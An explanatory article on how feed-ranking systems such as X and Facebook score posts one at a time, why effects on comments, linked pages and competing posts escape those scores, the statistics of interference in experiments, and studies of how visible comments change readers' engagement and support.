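# Item-level objectives and their spillover onto comments, links and other content

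## How systems score one item at a time

An item-level objective is a goal that a ranking system computes from the value of each item taken alone. An item is any single thing the system scores and chooses, such as a post, video, product or document. Social media feeds, video services, online shops and search engines mostly rank this way. But showing an item usually changes what else people see. A post brings its comments, a headline leads to a page, and each item takes up space on the screen that another could have filled. A spillover is the effect that acting on one thing has on another. Spillovers cause problems for ranking when they differ between items, because the item with the highest score may then not be the one that benefits people most.

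### From candidates to a sorted feed

A recommender system is software that picks a few items to show a particular person from a stock too large for anyone to look through. On a social network, the result is the feed, the column of posts people see when they open the app. The "For You" feed on X, formerly Twitter, is unusually well documented because the company published much of its code in 2023 and has released more since. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the 2025 version backwards from the finished feed to its inputs and described four stages.

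The system starts by gathering about 1,700 candidate posts. Some come from accounts the viewer follows, and others from strangers whose posts fit the viewer's interests. A machine-learning model then predicts how the viewer would react to each candidate. Filters before and after this step remove posts that are too old, already seen by the viewer, or flagged for safety. Finally, the system mixes the ranked posts with advertisements and suggested accounts to follow.

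The predictions are probabilities, one for each kind of reaction: a like, a reply, a repost and so on. The 2025 code has fifteen of them for every post. Nobody can sort a list by fifteen numbers at once, so the system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

s(u,i) = Σ w_k p_k(u,i)

Here u is the viewer, i is the post, and k runs over the kinds of reaction. The term p_k(u,i) is the predicted probability that viewer u reacts to post i in way k, and w_k is the weight the platform gives that reaction. The post with the highest s goes to the top. In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) rebuilt the 2023 algorithm to simulate how low-credibility posts spread. They distinguish the probabilities, which are forecasts that can be right or wrong, from the weights, which are the platform's judgment of what each reaction is worth.

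Outsiders could read the working weights of the newest system from August 13, 2026, when X added them to its public code. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like"), lists them, and these are some:

| Predicted reaction of the viewer | Weight |
|---|---|
| Opens an external link | 0.2 |
| Likes the post | 0.5 |
| Reposts it | 1 |
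| Replies to it | 5 |
| Copies its link to share it | 20 |
| Marks it "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Reports it | −234 |

Each weight multiplies the probability that one particular viewer will act, not a count of what other people have done. People soon divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and X's developers added a note to the code the next day to correct this. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a huge weight to affect the score noticeably. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a viewer has a 4% chance of liking a post, a 0.5% chance of replying, a 0.1% chance of copying the link and a 0.002% chance of reporting it. Multiplying each probability by its weight gives 0.020, 0.025, 0.020 and about −0.005, which add up to a score of 0.060.

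Platforms often change such weights, as the Knight First Amendment Institute noted in its analysis of the 2023 release. X has since cut the weight of a reply from 13.5 to 5. But the 2026 system still adds up weighted predictions, according to Li and Gao.

In the invented example, the largest term rewards a post for the chance that *this viewer* will reply to it. The term doesn't account for the replies already under the post, which the viewer may read, or for how the new reply will affect people who read it later. If the viewer is equally likely to reply to two posts, both earn 5 points times that probability, even if one is likely to start a quarrel and the other a good conversation. So a formula can give comments a lot of weight and still have no term for what the comments are like.

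### Why items get separate scores

The simplest reason to score items one at a time is that it takes much less computation. Scoring 1,700 candidates individually takes 1,700 scores. Judging whole screens of 35 posts instead would mean comparing more than 10^72 possible sets, even ignoring order. No computer can do that in the time a feed takes to load. Shortcuts exist, but they all have to skip most of the comparisons.

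The available data also make it easier to score items one at a time. A platform's logs naturally come as rows that each record a viewer, a post and a reaction, such as a like. A popular post may have a million such rows, but any given combination of 35 posts has probably appeared on a screen only once, so a model has almost no data to learn that combination's effect from.

Separate scores are also reusable, and X's current design depends on this. PPC Land (2026) dates the system's first release to January 20, 2026, and X (2026) describes its ranker as a transformer adapted from its Grok language model. A transformer normally lets every part of its input draw on every other part, through an operation called attention, so it could compare candidates with one another while scoring them. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an undated blog walk-through of the August 2026 code, X prevents this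 by letting each candidate draw on information about the viewer but not on the other candidates. A post's score therefore stays the same whichever posts are in the batch with it. This lets the system store up to 750 scored posts for three minutes and, if at least 500 are still available when the viewer refreshes, skip the search and the scoring.

So yes, X's newest published code scores candidates independently. The order in which they appear is another matter, because several later steps do look across posts:

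- A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third keeps 43.75%, and the share never falls below 25%.
- A diversity step, which covers roughly the top 150 posts, trades some score for less resemblance among the posts it selects.
- If several posts from one conversation survive, only the one with the highest score stays.
- The advertising system may reorder posts so that advertisements sit beside suitable ones.

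The code contains a mode that would score each post relative to the average of its batch, but X ships it switched off. These steps all deal with repetition or ad placement, and none of them, as the walk-through describes them, estimates whether the replies under a post are worth reading.

The walk-through's writer traced the code with the help of AI, which makes it weaker evidence than a formal audit, though its weights agree with those that Antipov reports. The published code may also differ from the code that runs. *Auf GitHub*, by Pensler, reports that Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, told TechCrunch that people get the central ranking code. Bekavac and Mayer caution that outsiders cannot confirm that any such release matches the running system. Their audit of the 2025 code found 13 places where the running system depended on something that X had left out, including the ranking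 model and the values of its 30 weights.

### Posts and comments under different systems

Meta publishes no comparable code for Facebook, but it does publish descriptions called system cards. They show that separate systems handle posts and the comments beneath them, so the division between the two goes beyond the scoring formula.

Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, updated in June 2026, covers suggested posts, which come from pages and groups the viewer may not follow. Meta covers posts from friends and followed pages in a separate system card. The recommendation system gathers public posts, uses signals about the posts and the viewer to make predictions, and ranks the posts. Meta lists predictions of how long the viewer will look at a post and whether they will like it, share it, take a screenshot of it, join a group or press the RSVP button on an event. None of the listed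 predictions is about the comments under the post.

Meta's *Facebook Feed Ranked Comments AI system*, updated in April 2026, describes a separate pipeline for comments. The system checks which comments the viewer may see. It puts comments by the viewer, their friends and the post's author near the top. It scores the rest, partly by their relevance to the post and their popularity, and then filters out comments that may break Meta's rules. Its predictions include whether the viewer will like a comment, whether the comment looks abusive, and whether it contributes something good to the conversation.

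Going by these lists, information passes in one direction, from the post to the comment system. The comment system uses facts about the post, such as its topic and its author's follower count, when it scores the comments. The post system has no listed prediction through which the quality of the comments could raise or lower the post. Meta says that it lists only "some of the significant predictions", so the missing entry suggests but doesn't prove that no such prediction exists.

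One entry on Meta's comment card is an exception to this pattern: a prediction of how likely a comment is to "generate meaningful replies". It concerns the replies beneath the comment being scored, and the word "meaningful" refers to their quality. Meta evidently can build such a prediction for comments, but it lists none for suggested posts.

### Three units and three kinds of link

It helps to separate three things that ordinary talk about "optimising the feed" runs together. The unit of objective is what the goal scores. The unit of action is what the system changes. The unit of effect is where the consequences land. On X the unit of objective is one post for one viewer, and the unit of action is nearly the same: the place of that post in that viewer's feed. The units of effect are far more various. They include the viewer, the post's author, the people whose replies now get readers, whoever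 receives a copied link, and the authors of posts that lost their place. An item-level objective would be harmless if all the consequences landed on the viewer-and-post pair that it scores. (Statisticians treat the case where they do not as interference, which the next section defines.)

Consequences travel from an item to other things along three kinds of link.

**Attachment** connects an item to the content the platform shows with it: comments, replies, and notes that add context or dispute a claim. Viewers hardly choose to see this content, since it appears with the post or is one tap away.

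**Reference** joins an item to something that people reach through it, such as the page behind a hyperlink or the original behind a reshare. X's formula has a term for the chance that the viewer opens an external link, weighted at 0.2, but no term for the quality of the page. Copying a link has a weight of 20, the largest positive weight among the familiar reactions, even though the model predicts the reactions of the viewer and not those of the person who will open the copied link.

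**Competition** links items that need the same limited resource. The most obvious is space in the feed. X's code selects 50 posts and shows 35 of them, so a post that gains a place takes it from another. Items also compete for viewers' time and for a place in the training data. A post that nobody sees leaves no record of how people would have reacted to it, so the model learns nothing about posts like it. X partly remedies this by lifting one little-seen post by a small author towards the fifteenth or sixteenth place in the feed.

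### A worked example

Take two posts that compete for one place. Post A is worth 1.0 to the reader and post B is worth 0.8, in whatever unit the platform uses for value. Of the people who see either post, 40% open the comments. The comments under A are nasty, and reading them is worth −1.0. Those under B are mildly helpful, at +0.2. An item-level objective compares 1.0 with 0.8 and picks A. The average totals come out the other way round:

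A: 1.0 + 0.4 × (−1.0) = 0.60

B: 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.88

The system loses 0.28 per viewer even though it predicts the value of both posts exactly. The comment ranker may not have failed either, since −1.0 may be the best result that any ranking of the comments under A could achieve.

The result depends on q, the share of people who open the comments. A is worth 1.0 − q and B is worth 0.8 + 0.2q, so the two are equal when q is one sixth, or about 17%. Below that, ranking by item score picks the right post. It would also pick the right post if both comment sections were equally nasty, because the same loss on both sides leaves the order unchanged. The ranking depends on how much the linked content differs between the candidates, compared with how much the items differ.

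If the same people open the comments under either post, most viewers would prefer A, even though it is worse on average. The 60% who never see the comments are better off with A, at 1.0 against 0.8, while the other 40% get 0 from A and 1.0 from B.

A good model can pick up some of these effects by itself, because its training data come from people who saw posts with comments attached. If A's comments drive readers to mute the author, the log records the muting and the predictions for similar posts shift. A real item score therefore usually reflects linked content more than the 1.0 in the example does. But this correction works only through reactions that have a weight, and only if the weight has the right sign. The log has no record of how a reader felt if they close the comments feeling worse and do nothing. And when comments make readers angry enough to reply, the correction goes in the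 wrong direction, because X's formula counts a likely reply in the post's favour.

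## What it means for one item's treatment to affect another

Any claim about a post's effect on its readers, its comments or competing posts compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Statisticians express this comparison with potential outcomes, the results a unit would have under each treatment it might get. A treatment is anything an experimenter or a ranking system can switch on or off, such as a larger preview image or a higher place in the feed. In the simplest trials, each unit has two potential outcomes, one with the treatment and one without. A post has more than two if its outcome also depends on how other posts are treated.

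### One outcome for every combination of treatments

For posts numbered 1 to n, let z_i be 1 if post i gets the treatment and 0 if it does not. The vector z = (z_1, ..., z_n) is the full treatment assignment, and Y_i(z) is the outcome of post i under that assignment. With three posts, Y_1(1,0,0) is the outcome of post 1 when only post 1 is treated, and Y_1(1,1,1) is its outcome when all three are. There are 2^n possible assignments, which is eight for three posts.

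*Average versus expected causal effects under interference* (Karwa, Airoldi and Rubin, 2026) puts these numbers in a table with a row for each unit and a column for each possible assignment. For the 35 posts that X shows at a time, the table would have 35 rows and about 34 billion columns, of which an experiment reveals one.

*Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference* (2017) defines one unit as interfering with another if changing the first unit's treatment would change the second's outcome under at least one treatment assignment. Interference can be one-way. For example, a big news story may draw readers away from a hobbyist's post, even though the post could never draw readers away from the story.

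Most analyses of experiments assume that nothing of the kind happens. The stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA, implies that

Y_i(z) = Y_i(z_i)

so that each row of the table holds only two different numbers, however many columns it has. The statistician Donald Rubin's definition, which *Regression and Causality* (2020) quotes, requires a unit's outcome to be the same "no matter what treatments the other units receive". It also requires that the treatment come in only one version, so that a unit's outcome doesn't depend on how it came to be treated. The rule about versions sounds like a technicality, but it becomes important once somebody tries to define interference away.

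Agricultural researchers can sometimes make the assumption of no interference roughly true. *Interference and Sensitivity Analysis* (2015) mentions leaving fallow rows between plots so that a treatment applied to one plot does not reach the next. A feed has no such gaps, and the same person reads the posts one after another.

### Why some restriction is unavoidable

Basse and Airoldi (2017) proved in *Limitations of design-based causal inference and A/B testing* that, in general, even a platform with millions of users cannot rely on data alone and assume nothing about who affects whom. Suppose the experimenter wants the average outcome if every post gets the treatment, minus the average if none does. If outcomes can depend on the assignment in any way at all, the results under one assignment carry no information about the results under another, so only the assignments that treat every post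 or no posts are informative about this difference.

An experiment that always treats exactly half the posts can never show what happens when all of them are treated or when none are. For such designs, no unbiased estimator exists, meaning no method that is right on average over repeated runs. Tossing a coin for each post makes both cases possible. Suppose ten posts have a true average of 9 if all are treated and 10 if none are. An unbiased estimator gives 9,216 when every coin lands heads (all treated), −10,240 when every coin lands tails (none treated), and zero otherwise. Each extreme has a 1 in 1,024 chance of occurring, so the estimates average −1, the correct difference, but no single estimate is useful.

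Basse and Airoldi show that when interference can take any form, every estimator has some set of potential outcomes on which its mean squared error is at least M²/8, for outcomes between 0 and M, regardless of sample size. On a scale from 0 to 10, that is a typical error of about 3.5. Without interference, their bound for an even split of 10,001 posts gives a typical error of at most 0.2. The theorem concerns the worst case, and plenty of real interference is milder, but the experimenter needs outside knowledge to rule out the bad cases.

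### Shrinking the table

The simplest restriction is to sort units into groups, which might be villages or households, and assume that effects stay inside each group. This assumption is called partial interference, and Hudgens and Halloran developed much of its theory in 2008. *Analyzing two-stage experiments in the presence of interference* (2016) analyses a school attendance experiment under the assumption that a letter to one family doesn't change attendance in another, which fails if friends skip school together. For a platform, the natural group would be a post and its comment thread, and the assumption fails when someone carries an argument from one thread into another.

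Dividing units into groups may not shrink the table enough, since even twenty units have more than a million possible assignments. Hudgens and Halloran therefore also assumed that only the proportion of treated units in a group matters, not which units they are. *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference* (Aronow and Samii, 2013) generalised this into the exposure mapping, a rule that takes the full assignment and facts about a unit, such as its links, and returns a short label. The researcher assumes that a unit's outcome is the same under all assignments that give it the same label. A common version has four labels: treated or untreated, with or without at least one treated neighbour.

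An exposure mapping can greatly reduce the number of potential outcomes. A post with ten links has 2,048 if it could respond to any pattern of treatment across itself and those links. By the formulas of Karwa and colleagues, it has 22 if only the number of treated links matters, and four if it matters only whether any are treated. Aronow and Samii point out that a correct mapping restores a form of SUTVA. The assumption holds for exposures, though it still fails for treatments, so the researcher can compare exposures as if they were treatments.

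Even with a correct mapping, an estimate can be imprecise. To estimate what happens when every post is treated, without further assumptions about the outcomes, an experimenter needs posts that were treated along with all their neighbours. If a coin toss decides each post's treatment, a post with ten neighbours has a 1 in 2,048 chance of meeting this condition. Basse and Airoldi studied this problem in networks where every pair of units has the same chance of being linked. They found that the variance of the usual estimator goes to zero in large samples if that chance is below 1/n, where n is the number of units, but not if it is 1/√n or more. For a million posts, these thresholds correspond to averages of about one link per post and about a thousand.

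### A test that gains 2 and a launch that loses 1

Suppose the treatment is a larger preview image and the outcome is the value that readers get from a post, on an invented scale:

Y_i = 10 + 2Z_i − 3S_i

Z_i is 1 if post i has the larger image. S_i is the share of posts linked to post i that have the larger image. Posts are linked if they appear on the same screens. A larger image helps its own post stand out but distracts from nearby posts.

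| Value of a post | No linked posts treated | Half treated | All treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the larger image | 10 | 8.5 | 7 |
| With the larger image | 12 | 10.5 | 9 |

When a test treats half the posts at random, about half the posts around any given post are treated, whether or not that post is treated itself. The test therefore compares the two numbers in the middle column, 10.5 and 8.5, and finds a gain of 2. But giving every post the larger image moves each one from the top left of the table to the bottom right, from 10 to 9, a loss of 1. A larger test would make the platform more confident in the gain of 2 without revealing this loss.

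The direct effect is the change in a post's outcome when its own treatment changes and the other posts' treatments stay fixed, which is +2 here. The indirect effect is the change in a post's outcome when the other posts' treatments change and its own stays fixed. It is −3 when the other posts go from all untreated to all treated. The total effect compares treating every post with treating none, and here it is the sum of the two, −1.

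*Average Direct and Indirect Causal Effects under Interference* (Hu, Li and Wager, 2021) instead starts from the unit causing the effect. Its indirect effect adds up what one unit's treatment does to all the other units, then averages these totals over the units. In a model of this form, the indirect effect is also −3, so the figure can equally stand for the harm a large image does to its neighbours. That reading suits a ranking system better because it attributes the harm to the post whose treatment caused it.

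The direct and indirect effects don't always simply add. Suppose a large image were more useful among other large images, by an extra 2 × Z_i × S_i. The direct effect would then be 2 when no linked posts have the image, 3 when half do and 4 when all do, and a full launch would gain 1. Specifying the direct effect therefore requires saying which treatment the other units receive.

In the original example, the average over all posts is 10 minus the share treated. The test itself lowers the average from 10 to 9.5, and each step of a rollout lowers it further. Treated posts still average 2 more than untreated ones at every step, so anyone looking only at that gap would continue the rollout.

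A cash-transfer experiment in Kenya by Haushofer and Shapiro, discussed in *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (Aronow, Eckles and colleagues, 2020), found a similar pattern in real data. Half the households in randomly chosen villages received about $400. Three years later, recipients were consuming $235 a month, their neighbours who got nothing $188, and households in villages without the programme $217. Compared with households in villages without the programme, recipients were consuming $18 more and their neighbours $29 less, and the treated villages as a whole, at $211, were no better off. Comparing recipients only with their neighbours gives a difference of $47, which adds the neighbours' shortfall to the recipients' gain. Aronow and colleagues add that a trial with half the households treated may not show what would happen if all of them were paid. In the invented example, we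 can calculate the effect of a full launch only because we know the formula in advance.

### When the exposure mapping is wrong

Real experimenters have no formula and must guess the mapping. Sävje (2021), in *Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings*, observes that researchers usually use a mapping both to define the effect they want to study and to assume that nothing else about the assignment matters. But a vaccine researcher can study spillovers within households without assuming that infections never pass between households.

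If the mapping is wrong, a unit has several outcomes under the same label, so there is no single outcome to estimate. Sävje instead averages those outcomes, giving each the weight it has in the experiment. The standard estimator, which weights each observed outcome by the inverse of the unit's chance of that exposure, is unbiased for this average however wrong the mapping is. In the example, an analyst who ignored the linked posts would be using a wrong mapping and get +2, which is correct when half the posts have the larger image.

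*Causal Inference on Networks under Misspecified Exposure Mappings* (2026) warns that existing methods give incorrect estimates when the mapping is wrong. This does not contradict Sävje, because an estimate can be right about the average over the experiment's own assignments and wrong about the effect the analyst wanted to measure. A platform deciding on a launch usually wants to know the effect of the launch.

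The estimate also has to converge as the sample grows. Sävje shows that it does, even when the mapping misses a lot, provided that what it misses is only weakly related across units. The estimate may not converge if something unmodelled affects every unit at once. A vaccine trial might be large enough to produce herd immunity under some assignments and not others. A market might have two stable states, with the treatments determining which one it enters. On a social network, a treatment might change the general tone of commenting. Sävje suggests isolating parts of the market from one another, or choosing a design that keeps the whole market in one state. Keeping the market in one state gives a stable estimate, but no evidence about a different state that a full launch might cause.

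Under some designs, interference cannot be detected from the data. Suppose four posts form a ring, each linked to the two beside it, and an experiment treats two adjacent posts chosen at random. Every post then has exactly one treated neighbour, whichever pair is chosen. Under the formula above, every treated post scores 10.5 and every untreated post 8.5 in every possible run, so no analysis of the data could uncover the −3 interference term. *On the Foundations of the Design-Based Approach* (2025) addresses such cases in general. For a given design, SUTVA cannot be distinguished from a weaker condition that covers only the assignments the design can produce.

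Researchers disagree about whether data can show that a mapping is wrong. *Randomization tests for model specification in causal inference under network interference* (2026) proposes a test of the hypothesis that a mapping leaves no error under any assignment, and extends it to several candidate mappings at once. *On the Impossibility of Specification Testing of Interference Models* (2026) argues that mappings of this kind cannot be tested. Sävje also considers a mapping's correctness unverifiable. Tests of very precise hypotheses, such as that the treatment changed nothing for anyone, are better justified, because such a hypothesis specifies every entry in the table. But rejecting such a hypothesis doesn't show which mapping to use instead.

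### Four problems that look like spillover

A ranking that goes wrong through its comments may have several faults at once, and they need different repairs.

A bad proxy measures the right unit in the wrong way. For example, clicks overstate what a post with a misleading headline is worth to the person who clicks, and a better measure of that person's benefit would solve the problem. Replies are harder to classify because they can involve both a bad proxy and a spillover. X's formula rewards a likely reply whether the viewer is about to write thanks or an insult, which makes it a bad proxy for what the viewer gets out of the post. The insult's effect on people who later read it is a spillover, and the formula would still omit it even if X could measure the viewer's own experience perfectly.

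Confounding occurs when a third factor affects both the supposed cause and the result. Posts about elections, for example, may have both hostile comments and unhappy readers because of their topic. Randomising the treatment removes this kind of confounding but not necessarily interference, as *Network experiment designs for inferring causal effects under interference* explains. Even in a randomised experiment, however, exposure to treated neighbours can be confounded. If each post has an even chance of treatment, a post with one link has a 50% chance of at least one treated neighbour, while a post with ten links has a 99.9% chance. Heavily linked posts also tend to be popular, so comparing posts that have treated neighbours with posts that have none would largely compare popular posts with obscure ones, and could show a spillover where none exists. Aronow and colleagues address this by calculating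 each unit's chance of each exposure from the known design and weighting the results accordingly.

An externality, in economics, is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on someone other than the decision-maker. It can exist without interference, which is when one unit's treatment affects another unit's outcome. If each power plant pollutes only one town, in its own closed valley, then a filter on one plant doesn't affect any other plant's town, and there is no interference. The illness in the town is still an externality if the plant's owner doesn't pay for it. In open country with wind, each town's health depends on several plants. *Bipartite Causal Inference with Interference* (Zigler and Papadogeorgou, 2018) studies that situation with 473 American power plants and 23,458 postal areas. Interference without an externality is common in feeds. Two articles from one publisher may compete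 for the same reader, so each affects the other's readership, but the publisher bears the whole loss and gets the whole gain.

A reader upset by the comments is the hard case. Suppose a platform randomises readers, and each reader's mood depends only on their own feed. SUTVA then holds between readers, and an ordinary test measures the harm correctly. But if the platform counts only advertising income, the harm is still an externality, and a better experimental design would not change that.

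In AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, a side effect is a change that a system makes to the world and that its goal leaves out. The standard example is a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because its goal covers only dirt. An effect counts as a side effect if the goal omits it, whoever or whatever it affects. A video that keeps a viewer up until three in the morning may have a bad side effect on that viewer, whose enjoyment the system is scoring, with no spillover to anyone else. Conversely, if a platform adds a well-measured term for the quality of the thread beneath each post, the effect on comment readers is still a spillover but no longer a side effect, because the goal now includes it. Estimating the new term still requires an experiment that handles interference.

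### Whether comments are part of the item

All of this assumes that a post and its comments are separate items. If one instead treats a post and its thread as a single item, there is no spillover between them.

The image example shows what such a move does. Suppose the linked posts form closed groups, in which every post is linked to every other, and the platform gives the larger image either to a whole group or to none of it. Count each group as one unit, with the average value of its posts as its outcome:

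Y_g = 10 − Z_g

With the new unit, the share S drops out, SUTVA holds, and the treatment effect is −1. Nothing has changed for the readers. A large image still adds 2 to its own post, and the large images around it still subtract 3. The interference no longer appears in the notation because the new unit contains both the posts that cause it and the posts it affects.

The unit can also be widened to include comments. Counting post A from the previous section together with its thread lowers its value from 1.0 to 0.60 and makes the spillover part of the direct effect of showing A. But this changes only the analysis, and a ranking formula that scores the post alone will still give it 1.0.

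Zigler and Papadogeorgou describe two ways to merge units like this. A researcher can add up outcomes around each treated unit, or invent a treatment for each outcome unit, such as the share of upwind power plants with filters. They consider merging reasonable when each outcome clearly belongs to one treated unit, as with pupils in a classroom. Comments under a post fit that description, but a web page that fifty posts link to and a reader who scrolls past 35 posts do not. An invented treatment also "may not correspond to any practicable intervention", since a regulator can order a filter for a plant but cannot install a share of filters in a town.

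Merging a post with its comments into one unit can still violate the other half of SUTVA, which rules out hidden versions of a treatment. If a post has three polite replies on Monday and three hundred hostile ones by Friday, "showing the post with its thread" refers to two different treatments, and the merged unit has no single outcome under it. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* traces failures of both halves of SUTVA to versions of a treatment that the researcher did not recognise or separate. Merging turns interference between units into variation within one, so the analyst still has to record what state the thread was in.

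The choice of unit should therefore depend on who can change what. Readers see a post and its comments together, so the bundle is a sensible unit for measuring the effect on them. But Facebook ranks posts and comments with separate systems, and either can change without the other. Showing a different post or moving the worst replies out of sight might recover the 0.4 lost under post A, but nobody could tell from a merged score of 0.60 which would help more.

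## What comments do to people who see the post

To measure how comments affect readers, an experimenter has to keep the post the same and change only the comments. Ordinary platform data can't isolate this effect, because posts that draw angry comments differ from posts that draw none, and platforms tend to show posts with a lot of activity to more people. The first experiments of this kind used invented blog posts in surveys. Recent ones have changed the comments under real Facebook posts or removed hostile content from people's screens for weeks at a time.

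### The "nasty effect"

Anderson, Brossard and colleagues gave this line of research its name in *The "Nasty Effect"* (2014). They asked 1,183 Americans to read a balanced blog post about nanosilver, tiny silver particles that manufacturers add to products to kill bacteria. Half saw polite comments under the post, and the other half saw comments that made the same points but added insults.

The insults widened the disagreement about nanotechnology's risks between readers who already supported it and those who didn't, and between more and less religious readers. They didn't make readers as a whole think the technology was riskier.

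In a later experiment, *Toxic Talk* (2018), Anderson, Yeo and colleagues found that rude comments made readers see more bias in the article above them. In another, *Dangerous Minds?* (2016), Rösner, Winter and Krämer found that rude comments gave readers more hostile thoughts but did not make the readers' own comments ruder.

The original experiment was narrow. Participants read one post about a technology that few people had firm views on, with the comments in plain sight, and gave their opinions straight afterwards. The experiment also compared rude comments with polite ones, so it measured the effect of rudeness rather than the effect of having comments at all.

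### One post, four comment sections

In *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, Donati and Song (2026) varied whether the comments on a post agreed with it. They worked with Color of Change, an American racial justice organisation, and bought Facebook ads to show its posts.

The researchers first collected real comments by showing posts on five topics to about 135,000 people in January and February 2025. The posts drew roughly 1,500 comments and 12,000 reactions (the one-click likes, hearts and angry faces). Most of the reactions were supportive but most of the comments were hostile, so the comments alone gave a badly misleading picture of the audience. In strongly Democratic areas, about 10% of viewers reacted and 0.8% commented, compared with 7.5% and 1.3% in strongly Republican areas. GPT-4 classed only about one comment in ten as offering facts or elaboration.

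For the main experiment, in March and April 2025, they showed a post about environmental justice to 1,054,015 new people. They sorted postal areas into 18 audiences by voting record and racial composition, and Facebook's testing tool randomly divided each audience among four versions of the post:

- no visible comments
- two comments supporting the post
- two comments opposing it
- one comment of each kind

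The last three versions displayed a count of 20, 30 or 40 comments, but only two could be read. The first version displayed a count at or near zero. Comparing the first version with the others therefore mixes the effect of the comments with the effect of the displayed count, while comparing the other three with each other isolates the effect of what the comments said.

Viewers could still write comments, which would have changed the thread for later viewers. This is the kind of interference defined in the previous section. To prevent it, Donati and Song ran a program that hid each new comment as soon as it appeared. The commenter could still see it and had no sign that others couldn't.

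Facebook's advertising system could also have skewed the test, because it learns who responds to each advertisement and looks for more people like them. Two versions of a post can therefore reach different audiences even in a randomised test, which researchers call divergent delivery. If men were quicker to click on the version with opposing comments, the system might show that version to more men, and any difference in results could then reflect the audience instead of the comments. Donati and Song gave the versions equal budgets, launched them together, capped views at one per person and set the campaign to reach as many people as possible instead of seeking engagement. They also spent enough to reach nearly everyone in each audience, so the system had little choice over who saw each version. The share of men was between 52.2% and 52.5% in all four groups.

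### A 43% rise that rests on two dozen people

An earlier draft, Donati and Song (2026), in *Social Media Comments*, has the detailed results. Converted to rates per 10,000 people who saw the post, they are:

| | No comments | Supportive | Mixed | Opposing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the post and did nothing else | 25.4 | 30.3 | 30.3 | 30.2 |
| Reactions, comments and shares | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
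| Clicks on the link | 22.8 | 23.1 | 24.0 | 26.2 |

The first row is a check on the experiment. Nobody could see what the comments said before opening the post, so the three versions with comments should have had the same opening rate, and they did. If Facebook had shown these versions to different kinds of people, the rates would probably have differed.

Compared with no comments, opposing comments raised reactions, comments and shares by 43% in the September revision (45% in the April draft) and link clicks by 15%. Supportive comments had little effect on either measure.

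These percentages are based on very small counts. Each version reached about 264,000 people, but the 43% rise amounts to only about two dozen interactions on top of about 53. The difference between opposing and supportive comments is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002), but its size is uncertain. The rise in clicks is more certain because the counts are larger, with about 90 extra clicks on top of 600. But when Donati and Song counted visits to the organisation's website instead of clicks, the rise under opposing comments shrank to 11%, and they could detect no difference between opposing and supportive comments. They consider the visit count less reliable because it depends on a tracking tool and can count the same person twice.

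Men and people in conservative areas accounted for most of the response. Women's behaviour hardly changed. Opposing comments roughly doubled interactions in strongly Republican areas, while the effects in strongly Democratic areas were small and imprecise. Yet most of the extra interactions supported the post. Perhaps visible disagreement moved sympathisers to speak up, but the data on tone don't include location, so it's unclear whether these sympathisers were in conservative areas. Donati and Song also counted every share as supportive, although people sometimes share posts to mock them.

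Rudeness probably doesn't explain the result. An automated classifier rated the comments in the three versions about equally toxic on average, and the result held when Donati and Song dropped posts with highly toxic comments. Unlike the nanosilver experiment, which varied the insults and held the arguments fixed, this one varied the arguments while toxicity stayed roughly constant, and disagreement alone was enough to change what people did.

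### Why the score goes up when the author loses

Donati and Song could not learn from Facebook what viewers thought, so they ran a companion experiment on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They recruited 5,077 Americans and analysed responses from the 3,868 who passed an attention check and finished. Each person saw three Color of Change posts with either no comments, two supportive comments each or two opposing comments each. In this experiment, the comments were visible without a click.

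Participants who saw no comments spent 64 seconds on the three posts, and those who saw either kind of comment spent 25 to 28 seconds longer. Only opposing comments changed participants' views, causing a small shift of 0.13 standard deviations away from the organisation's position on an index of attitudes.

Participants also entered a lottery for $100 and decided whether to give some of the prize to Color of Change if they won. Among those who saw the post without comments, 73% promised to give some. Opposing comments lowered that share by about five percentage points, a relative drop of 7.2% (7.5% in the April draft), but had no clear effect on newsletter sign-ups.

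Donati and Song explain both results with a model of attention. Opposing comments stand out because they contrast with the post, so people pay more attention to the post and its thread together, and some of them click or react. But a larger part of that attention goes to the comments, which then count for more when people form an opinion. Put the post's position at +1 and the opposing comments at −1, and suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader gives the comments 30% of the weight. The reader ends up at

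0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

Supportive comments are also at +1, so the average stays at 1 whatever their weight. This would explain why supportive comments had so little effect on attitudes while opposing comments had some. Another possible explanation is that readers take the comments as a sign of what most people think. Democrats who saw opposing comments did estimate that fewer people held progressive views, but the shift was smaller among Republicans and absent among independents.

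A score built from clicks, reactions and viewing time would be higher with the opposing thread, because all three increased. The platform would credit the increase to the post, although the post was the same in every version and two commenters had caused the change. The organisation's advertising dashboard would also show an improvement, because each click cost about $4.00 instead of $4.69. Neither the score nor the dashboard would show the loss of support.

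The effect on total donations depends on who the extra visitors are. Suppose 100 people would have clicked on a post without comments, and opposing comments bring 15 more. If all 115 give 7.2% less often than usual, donations still rise by about 7%. If the original 100 give 7.2% less often and the extra 15 are just curious and give nothing, donations fall by about 7%. The organisation breaks even when the extra visitors give about half as often as the others. Donati and Song make a similar calculation and suspect that the extra visitors are less generous, because more of them come from less progressive areas.

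The calculation uses the 7.2% figure from a setting where everyone was shown the comments. Many people who click on Facebook never open the comments, so the true loss per visitor should be smaller. However, the calculation omits people who read the comments, thought less of the organisation and never clicked.

No one has measured donations by people who saw these comments on Facebook. The plan for Donati and Song's (2025) study, *The Impact of Comments on Social Media Campaigns*, listed newsletter sign-ups on the organisation's website as a main outcome, but the main Facebook results cover only clicks and website visits. The plan also aimed to reach 2.5 million people, and the campaign reached about a million. This version of the plan dates from a month after the campaign ended, though Donati and Song state that they registered both experiments before running them.

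The lost support isn't harmful in itself. Color of Change would call it a failure, but the people who wrote the opposing comments would call it a success. If a comment corrects a false claim in a post, support for the post ought to fall. The experiment shows that comments can move a post's engagement and the support it wins in opposite directions, so a platform can't use one as a stand-in for the other.

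### Hiding toxic content for six weeks

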